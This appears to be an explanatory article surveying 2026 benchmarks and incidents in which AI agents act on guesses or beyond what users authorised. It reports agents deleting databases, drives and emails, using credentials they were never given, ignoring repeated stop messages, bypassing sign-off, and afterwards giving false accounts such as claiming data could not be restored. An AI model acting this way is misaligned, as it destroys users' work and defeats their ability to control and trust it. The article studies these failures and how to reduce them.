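If people catch only a small share of dangerous commands, safety depends heavily on how often agents issue them. In 2026, several research groups measured this by giving agents ordinary, well-meant requests that left something unsaid. The agents often went ahead anyway, sometimes without a fact they needed and sometimes without permission.

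### Missing facts and missing permission

Anthropic logged an incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job," meaning a program running on a cluster of shared computers. According to Anthropic, the agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

An action is premature when the agent acts on a guess although it could have asked for the missing fact or looked it up. Suppose a user with two jobs running asks an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picks one. The agent had permission to cancel either job but didn't know which one the user meant. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose instead that the user gave the exact job number, and the agent cancelled that job and then a colleague's job to free up memory for the user's next run. The agent had every fact it needed,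 but no permission for the second cancellation.

An agent can guess at a fact and exceed the user's authority with a single command. Anthropic points out that the job with the closest name might have belonged to someone else. In that case, the agent's wrong guess would have led it to delete something the user had no authority over.

An agent that is missing information needs to ask a question such as "Which job do you mean?", while one that only needs permission can ask "May I cancel this one?" *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested what agents do when the user simply answers yes. After a plain request for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. After a question that asked for both permission and information, it went ahead only 75% of the time, since a yes doesn't supply the missing fact.

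Anthropic uses "overeager" more loosely, applying it to the agent that deleted remote branches even though that agent had first misread the request. The narrower meaning better fits another case in the log, in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other access tokens. That agent had interpreted the request correctly, but nobody had said it could use credentials that might have been meant for a different task.

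Agents can also act too early when they could easily have looked up the missing fact. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a traveller's flight before checking whether the replacement the traveller wanted was available. The agents then reported that the rebooking had failed, and the traveller was left with no flight.

### One task in 32 wordings

To find out which kind of vagueness does the most damage, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark called UnderspecBench. It has 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote a fully explicit request for each task and then varied the wording on three scales:

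- **Clarity of intent**, in four steps, from a plainly stated action to wording that leaves the agent to work out whether the user wants anything done now.
- **Certainty of target**, in four steps, from an object's full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, in two steps, from a contained system to a shared or production system where damage would spread and be impossible to undo.

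Each task had 32 wordings (4 × 4 × 2), for 2,208 prompts in all. The files, the tools and the one action that counted as correct stayed the same throughout. After each run, a program compared the system's state with its state beforehand and recorded whether the agent had done what the user intended, changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

Ji and colleagues turned confirmation off for every run, so no person could stop a command. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. All three models ran in OpenCode, an open coding agent, and two also ran in their makers' own products. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent changed the wrong object or exceeded the scope of the task.

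| Agent and model | Asked a question | Acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs where it acted |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

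The 55.8–67.8% boundary-crossing rate in the paper's abstract covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0–46.3%. The difference matters most for DeepSeek-v4, which was no more likely than the other models to cross a boundary when it acted, but acted so often that it crossed one in nearly half of its runs.

Vague targets caused the most harm. When the request named a unique target, agents acted in 70.9% of runs and got 67.9% of those right. With the vaguest targets, they still acted in 59.5% of runs but got only 8.6% of those right. The share of all runs in which agents crossed a boundary therefore rose from about 23% to about 54%. These averages give more weight to DeepSeek-v4, which contributed more runs than the other models.

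Vague intent was less damaging, with the share of correct actions falling from 50.9% to 29.4% as the intent became less clear. An agent can often work out what to do with an object once it knows which object the user means. But even with a unique target, agents did more than the task needed in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, so better information wouldn't have prevented every error.

Agents were only slightly less likely to act when the stakes appeared higher. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Only the wording of the request changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found no difference. Still, a cautious employee who read the word "production" would probably stop to check more often. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models. Their agents declined to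 go ahead about equally often whether a flawed task would change something (63.0%) or only produce a report (62.0%).

The type of system mattered much more than the warning words. On seven of the nine types in UnderspecBench, agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% on systems that control deployment and traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring systems. Services on these last two types share settings, so a change meant for one service can easily affect others.

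In real use, a permission prompt might stop some of these errors. The user knows which branch they meant, so if they read a prompt that names the wrong one, they have a good chance of noticing. UnderspecBench doesn't measure how many errors a user would catch. It also used simplified copies of real systems and accepted only one correct action per task, so it may have marked some defensible choices as wrong.

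### Doing more than the user asked

UnderspecBench mainly tests agents that don't know exactly what the user wants. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that finish the task and keep going. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files: two project files, two pieces of junk, and an old settings file with the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

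Their benchmark, OverEager-Bench, has 500 scenarios. Each contains traps, which are actions that the task doesn't require and the user hasn't authorised. A run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one trap. To check that each scenario could be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones, the researchers compared scripted examples of both and kept the scenario only if the careful script triggered fewer traps. They then did about 7,500 runs with 15 combinations of product and model, again without permission prompts.

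#### Stating the scope

Before building their full set of scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 in two versions, one with a block of text stating what the user consented to and one without it. Removing the block raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios).

In that test, Claude Code was running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, and with a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, it rose from 3.9% to 21.1%. All three increases were statistically significant.

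The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the researchers also varied the style of the request, the files and the traps. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement of scope and about 12% of those with an explicit one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results from the 76 scenarios were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax test without the consent block, the rate was 6.6% in one run and 21.1% in another. Stating the scope probably helps, but 17 points is closer to the most it might achieve than to a typical benefit.

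#### The product around the model

The choice of product made a larger difference. Qu and colleagues compared three products that let the agent keep working (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) with OpenHands, which asks the user whether to continue. With the three models that all four products could run, overeager rates were 5.4–27.7% in the first three products and 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

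The extra caution didn't seem to reduce task completion. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than any of the others, but it had twice as long for each run, and the researchers excluded runs that still timed out. The products also have different built-in instructions and tools, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from asking.

The overeager rate also counts minor and serious oversteps equally. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest rate in the benchmark but triggered only 14 critical traps, while GLM-4.6 in the same product had less than half that rate and triggered 39. The automatic scoring was somewhat strict. Two people rechecked 50 runs and disagreed with 6 of the 25 it had flagged, all from one category of scenario.

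### Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions

Most agents outside programming have had far less testing. One benchmark that does cover them is AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) released in October in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Only 32 of its 286 tasks involve software development, and the rest cover areas such as office work, travel, healthcare and finance.

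The researchers wrote variations on 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. For each task, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by posting sensitive code on the forum through the user's account, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

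Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in an environment that does not block unauthorised actions and where a simulated user replies if the agent asks a question. They ran each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations.

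Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They designed their test tasks around boundaries that agents had already crossed and added some pressure to cross them, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But a single run understates the risk for someone who delegates the same kind of task repeatedly. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, the agent exceeded its authority at least once in 24.3% of cases.

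The benchmark includes 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task puts the agent under ordinary pressure, such as an unclear limit, a tempting item next to the right one, or an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. The other contains planted text with malicious instructions to take the unauthorised action or forged permission for it. Agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs with planted text.

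One likely reason is that developers train models to recognise attacks, and an inconvenient procedure doesn't look like an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. The result doesn't mean that malicious instructions are less dangerous, since real attackers can keep changing their text until something works.

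The stakes again made little difference. In 91 other pairs, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, but the gap wasn't statistically significant.

More reasoning didn't help overall either. The average rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect differed by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

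Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, the first question came after the first unauthorised action.

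### Newer models

UnderspecBench and OverEager-Bench tested older models than AuthorizationBench did, and two of the three models in UnderspecBench are among their makers' smaller ones. The rates from these two benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how the best current agents behave.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a flaw that should have made the agent stop or ask. An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, at 59.5%. When the flaw was a missing detail, Gemini scored 69.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 60.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 55.3%. When the requested action was ambiguous, Opus 4.7 scored 50.0% and the other two each scored 33.3%.

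Newer models weren't always better at stopping when they should. Across generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 points, respectively. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it, though they got better at completing sound tasks.

Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, reckless and destructive actions are "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the company's results for Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time on a test of destructive actions in production systems, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where the testers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

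The problem persists in later models. *claude fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's report on a later release, notes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that it recognises these actions as transgressions as it takes them. If that is right, telling the model which actions are off limits wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

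There is less evidence on whether newer models guess at missing facts. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 38% of tasks. That figure doesn't show how many of the other tasks needed a question.

### What might cause the guessing

Agents can follow clear rules about when to ask. Pochampally gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, written policies that specified whether to act or ask. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of case ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and their few errors were unnecessary questions.

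Without such rules, models were more cautious when judging actions than when taking them. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and let them choose whether to go ahead, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. All ten asked less often when they then had to carry out the tasks with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but asked the user anything at all in only 4.2% of its tasks. When judging, the models were 17 to 63 points less likely to go ahead if the action was irreversible.

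The two tests differed in several ways, so they don't show what causes the drop. When the models had to act, the task gave them no proposed action to evaluate and didn't mention permission. A model may be better at answering a question about permission than at recognising when permission is an issue.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents often had the information that should have stopped them. In tasks where the flaw appeared only partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it. Gathering more information wouldn't have helped those agents, because they didn't act on the evidence they had.

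#### Rewards for finishing

Ji and colleagues suspect that training leads agents to act before they have the information they need. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks but not for asking good questions, it will probably learn to finish tasks without asking. Benchmarks that score only completion would add to the problem, since they don't measure whether an agent guessed.

Agents can have little incentive to ask questions. When *PersonaCUABench* forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in every task, the average task grew from 28.1 steps to 37.6, while the completion score barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. Training on scores like these would give a model no reason to ask. But forced questions aren't necessarily useful, so the result doesn't show that good questions don't help.

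Training can make models ask more questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded models for the quality of their clarifying questions, not for task success, and the models both asked more questions and completed more tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a model to decide when a question is worthwhile, and the model asked one for 85.6% of vague instructions.

These experiments show that developers can train agents to ask questions, but they don't show that rewards for completion make agents ask less. That explanation is plausible but will remain unproven until someone tests it directly. A direct test would train the same model twice, changing only the reward for finishing, and compare how often each version guessed.

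#### No easy way to ask

Some products give the model a dedicated tool for asking the user a question, while in others the model asks by ending its turn with a question. Ji and colleagues think this difference explains why Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. They call this a conjecture because the two products also differ in other ways.

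Other results suggest that giving agents a tool for asking questions isn't enough. Every task in Pochampally's acting test offered a way to ask, but models still asked less than they had when judging. The agents in AuthorizationBench could all contact the user, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did so before finishing in 8.3% of runs, compared with 45.6% for Sonnet 5. In UnderspecBench, Haiku 4.5 asked often in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 hardly asked at all there. The model seems to matter at least as much as the tool.

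Instructions from the product could matter too, but nobody has measured how much auto mode's nudge to keep working adds to guessing.

#### No obvious question

Ji and colleagues offer a reason why agents asked steadily more questions as targets became vaguer, but not as intent did. An agent that finds three branches matching "the old one" can list them and ask which one the user means, but an agent with only a vague idea of what the user wants may have nothing so specific to ask.

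For Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest intent to 33.9% and then 63.1%, before falling to 49.6% at the vaguest. The explanation covers only that final drop, since the agent asked more often about the vaguest requests than about the clearest ones. It also fits the weak effect of high stakes, because a warning that a system is important doesn't leave any particular fact missing.

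The researchers measured the pattern but didn't test the explanation. They could test it by adding a short list of possible meanings to the vaguest requests. If agents then asked which one the user meant, they probably hadn't asked before because there was no obvious question to ask. If they picked one and carried on, the cause is something else.

#### Instructions lost in long sessions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The summary can easily leave out a restriction the user mentioned once, hours earlier.

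*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped users' instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than their descriptions of what to build. An agent could therefore continue adding a feature without the instruction not to touch the database. The paper also found that forcing compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models that can take in a million tokens (units of text), so a developer who looked only at those scores could miss the lost instructions.

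Instructions can also lose influence without being deleted. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that stay in a long conversation but get less of the model's attention. Only the deleted rules would need to be restored.

Compaction may also make agents worse at stopping. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled an agent's next action at points where it was about to finish, once from the full history and once from a summary. With the summary, the agent more often kept acting when it should have stopped. The researchers couldn't tell whether the summary had left something out, distorted the agent's progress, or included the right information, which the agent then misused.

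There is good evidence that compaction loses limits set by users, but it can't explain most of the guessing in the benchmarks. In UnderspecBench, the requests themselves are vague. AuthorizationBench capped its runs at five minutes and 35 turns, and one of its three harnesses never used compaction. Agents in that harness exceeded their authority in 19.7% of runs, compared with 18.1% and 19.6% in the other two. Lost instructions are more likely to matter in sessions that run overnight, which neither benchmark reproduces.

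## Documented incidents and what they show

### Summer Yue's inbox

TechBriefly (2026) reported that in February 2026 the autonomous agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had connected her main inbox to the agent, which ran on her Mac mini, and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She had also told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). She blamed compaction for the deletions.

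Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without problems. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said OpenClaw lost the instruction in the process.

Yue noticed quickly. A screenshot Willison described shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. She ran to the computer and shut down the processes. It's unclear how much mail she got back.

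The exchange shows no permission prompts, so the outcome depended on the model retaining and obeying one sentence. Yue was also watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong, as Anthropic expects experienced users to do. She saw the problem in time to save some of her mail, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her messages may have failed because they contained other words.

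Besides compaction, a leftover instruction may have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but wondered whether she had missed one. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said good results on the test inbox had made her overconfident. The agent replied with an apology and reported that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval in future. A saved rule might survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model could still fail to follow it.

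### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

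The agent ran the destructive commands without asking anyone. It apparently did so after some database queries came back empty, without finding out why. Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, and SaaStr says nobody could have enforced a true code freeze on the platform. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data.

Replit's agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget.

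The agent's account of the deletion is poor evidence for what happened. It wrote that it had "panicked" and had destroyed "months of work" on an app that Lemkin had been building for nine days. A model explaining a mistake can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that knowing this about models earlier wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone.

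The Stack was sceptical. It pointed out that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project, and that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to roll back changes. These are fair objections to the more dramatic versions of the story, but Masad accepted that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable".

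Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which would have blocked the agent from Lemkin's records. It also promised a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted it would enforce a freeze. In September, Replit (2025) introduced four autonomy levels, from carrying out a task list to "completely autonomous planning". They vary how much the agent plans and reviews, which isn't the same as specifying which actions need approval.

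### A test task that reached PocketOS's live data

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. According to the fullest account, founder Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

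To do that, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's software deleted the database without asking for confirmation. Crane said this took nine seconds.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. If so, the action was premature and overeager, since nobody had authorised the agent to use that token or delete anything. The incident resembles the case in Anthropic's log where an agent hit a login error and started looking for other tokens.

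The agent's explanation quoted one of its rules, which banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane considers the deletion a plain violation, although taken literally, the rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company. Ji and colleagues put more weight on the original task, which the user meant to apply only to the staging environment, though nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

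Crane's post doesn't mention Cursor's permission mode, so the command may have run automatically, matched an allow-rule, or appeared in a prompt that somebody approved. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot. But Railway independently confirmed the most important details, including the token and the request.

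For a day or so the loss looked permanent, because Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, while Crane helped those companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. The restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had spoken to Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then Crane's original post, which describes three months of reservations as gone, was spreading widely, and it had more than 6.8 million views within the week.

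Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards and Railway for giving every token blanket authority. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also writes that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website, the usual route, had 48 hours to undo it, while a direct request from a program, such as the agent's, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to direct requests.

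### Antigravity and Kiro

In some incidents, the user had already turned the prompts off. A developer identified as Tassos asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the agent issued a command that wiped his entire D: drive. He was using Turbo mode, which runs commands without user input. According to the agent's later message, the command had targeted the top level of the drive instead of the project folder, so the cause looks more like a botched command than a misunderstood request.

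Tassos accepted some of the blame because he had used Turbo mode. In the article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he argued that responsibility is shared when a tool can issue a catastrophic, irreversible command.

Other users have reported similar incidents. *CRITICAL BUG*, on Google's developer forum, describes Antigravity wiping a C: drive on July 21, 2026. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive*, a Cursor subscriber of more than a year wrote that Auto-Run was on because the model had never done anything like this before. A reply in another Cursor thread, *Critical incident*, explains that a destructive command runs without confirmation if Auto-Run is enabled or an allow-rule covers it, and that Windows had no equivalent to Cursor's extra sandbox layer on Macs. The evidence for each of these losses is a single user's account, but the explanation of the settings doesn't depend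 on those accounts.

The outage linked to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, is harder to classify. In December 2025, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending went down in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the system. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said the interruption was brief and prompted no customer inquiries.

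These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a misconfigured role can explain why Kiro was able to make the change but not why it did so. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kiro as inheriting the engineer's access and bypassing the two-person sign-off required for production changes.

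An Amazon spokesperson also said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, as PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reported. If that default worked as described, somebody either loosened the setting or approved the action. Amazon's public statements don't make clear which happened.

### Larger collections of reports

Five well-known cases may not be typical, so researchers have also gathered larger sets of reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage.

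The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. The software around the model was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review of actions in 105. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do. Six reports had both problems.

Those two headings cover all the user-related causes, so the study has no category for a clear prompt that a user approved without reading. The missing category doesn't mean such approvals are rare, since a user who clicks through a prompt may not remember seeing it, and one who does may be reluctant to post about it. The reports show that people turn prompts off and later regret it, but they provide very little evidence about habituation.

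In 56 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and compaction had removed the instruction in 28, with some reports counted in both groups. The incident with Yue's inbox would fall into the second group. The researchers point out that a better model alone can't solve that problem, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

The agents' reactions in the well-known cases were unusual. The agents in Yue's, Lemkin's and Tassos's cases all apologised, and Crane's produced what he called a confession. Among the reports in the larger collection that recorded a reaction, agents recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, and gave a false account in 11%. The well-known cases may have spread partly because screenshots of an apology attract attention.

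Recovery was also often harder than for Lemkin and Crane. Among the reports with a known outcome, users couldn't fully reverse the damage in 40%, needed substantial effort to repair it in 29%, and could fix it easily in 31%.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers more than file damage. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work, and found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts. The table shows the categories most relevant to when an agent should stop and ask.

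| Complaint | Number | Share of all complaints |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| It did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

Complaints about agents failing to ask outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This ratio doesn't mean that agents should ask three times as often, because few people write a post about a question that wastes a few seconds, while a failure to ask can lead to a deleted database. Mittal and colleagues also excluded general grumbling, such as calling an agent annoying, which may have removed some complaints about prompts.

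### What failed in each case

The table groups the named incidents by what went wrong and gives the closest matching counts from the 290 reports. An incident can appear more than once.

| What failed | Named incidents | Among the 290 reports |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The vendor's default | Replit | No separate count |
| A user's looser setting | Antigravity, possibly Kiro | 80 |
| An approved prompt | None confirmed, possibly Kiro or PocketOS | 31 with uninformative prompts |
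| A guess | PocketOS | Some of the 130 wrong actions |
| An instruction that nothing enforced | Yue's inbox, Replit, PocketOS | 56 |

Yue and Lemkin both relied on instructions telling the model to ask first, but the software would run the model's commands whether or not it asked. In a permission mode, the software holds the command until somebody answers, even if the model has lost every instruction it received. The two arrangements can look identical to the user for weeks, as they did with Yue's test inbox.

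A permission prompt would very likely have saved Yue's mail, because she was watching, understood what the commands would do, and objected within about a minute. Lemkin, who had warned the agent eleven times in capitals, would probably also have read a prompt carefully. Both differed from Anthropic's paid testers, who had no reason to expect trouble.

It is less clear whether a person reviewing the request would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The request contained the word "volumeDelete", which should make anyone pause, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A reviewer who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have assumed, as the agent did, that the volume belonged to staging. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

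Yue's case is the only one in which the agent wasn't doing software work. An email deletion is easier to judge than a shell command, since most people know which messages they want to keep, so confirmation prompts might work better for email. But a prompt for each of 200 deletions would soon become as repetitive as the prompts developers see.

### Why reports can't give a rate of harm

Public reports can't show how often agents cause damage in a given permission mode, because they don't include how many sessions ran in that mode or how many ended in damage. Uneventful sessions aren't reported publicly, and neither are many losses, because the user restores the file, complains privately to the vendor, or never finds out. In 8% of the file-misuse reports where the user's awareness was known, the affected user hadn't noticed the misuse, and the case became public only because security researchers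 described it.

A product with more public reports of damage can be safer than one with fewer. Suppose one agent damages files in 100 of a million sessions, and its users post a tenth of those incidents on a public issue tracker. Another damages files in 20 of 100,000 sessions, but its users mostly write to a support desk, and only one incident becomes public. The first agent has ten times as many public reports, but the second damages files twice as often per session. In the file-misuse study, 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub issues, and Claude Code had the most of any product, with 97. That may reflect how many people use it and where they report problems.

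The same problem affects comparisons between permission modes. Automatic approval contributed to about 28% of the 290 reports, and in June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures is weak evidence that bypass mode is hardly more dangerous than the alternatives, because the reports cover 13 products and end in March, many describe flaws that never harmed anyone, and a report that didn't mention the setting couldn't count towards the 28%.

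Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases, involving both chatbots and agents that take actions. The reports rarely documented approval requirements consistently enough to analyse, so the researchers sorted the cases only into low and high autonomy. All 12 of their failure types occurred at both levels, so keeping a person involved doesn't rule out any of them, but the study doesn't show how much it reduces them.

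The databases also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the two databases had collected incidents independently, this overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which they had recorded 30. Both rely on media reports, so they probably overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total is probably higher. Even that total would include only publicised incidents.

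Mittal and colleagues tested whether the failures people complain about most are also the ones most people experience. They showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of each type of failure and asked whether it had ever happened to them. The ranking from their answers had almost no correlation with the ranking from Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The scenario ranking is rough, since only 14 to 17 people judged each type. Before seeing the scenarios, the same people had described a failure of their own, and those descriptions didn't match the scenario ranking either. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

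## Asking less often and at better moments

Users gradually pay less attention when an agent asks about everything, but an agent that never asks has to guess. Whether a particular question is worth asking depends on four quantities.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, *d* the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting them. (This is the earlier test for whether a prompt is worth showing, applied to a single decision. Here *d* and *c* have new meanings.) An agent that acts without asking loses *p* × *L* on average. If it asks first, the user catches some of the errors and the average loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the interruption adds *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

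*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

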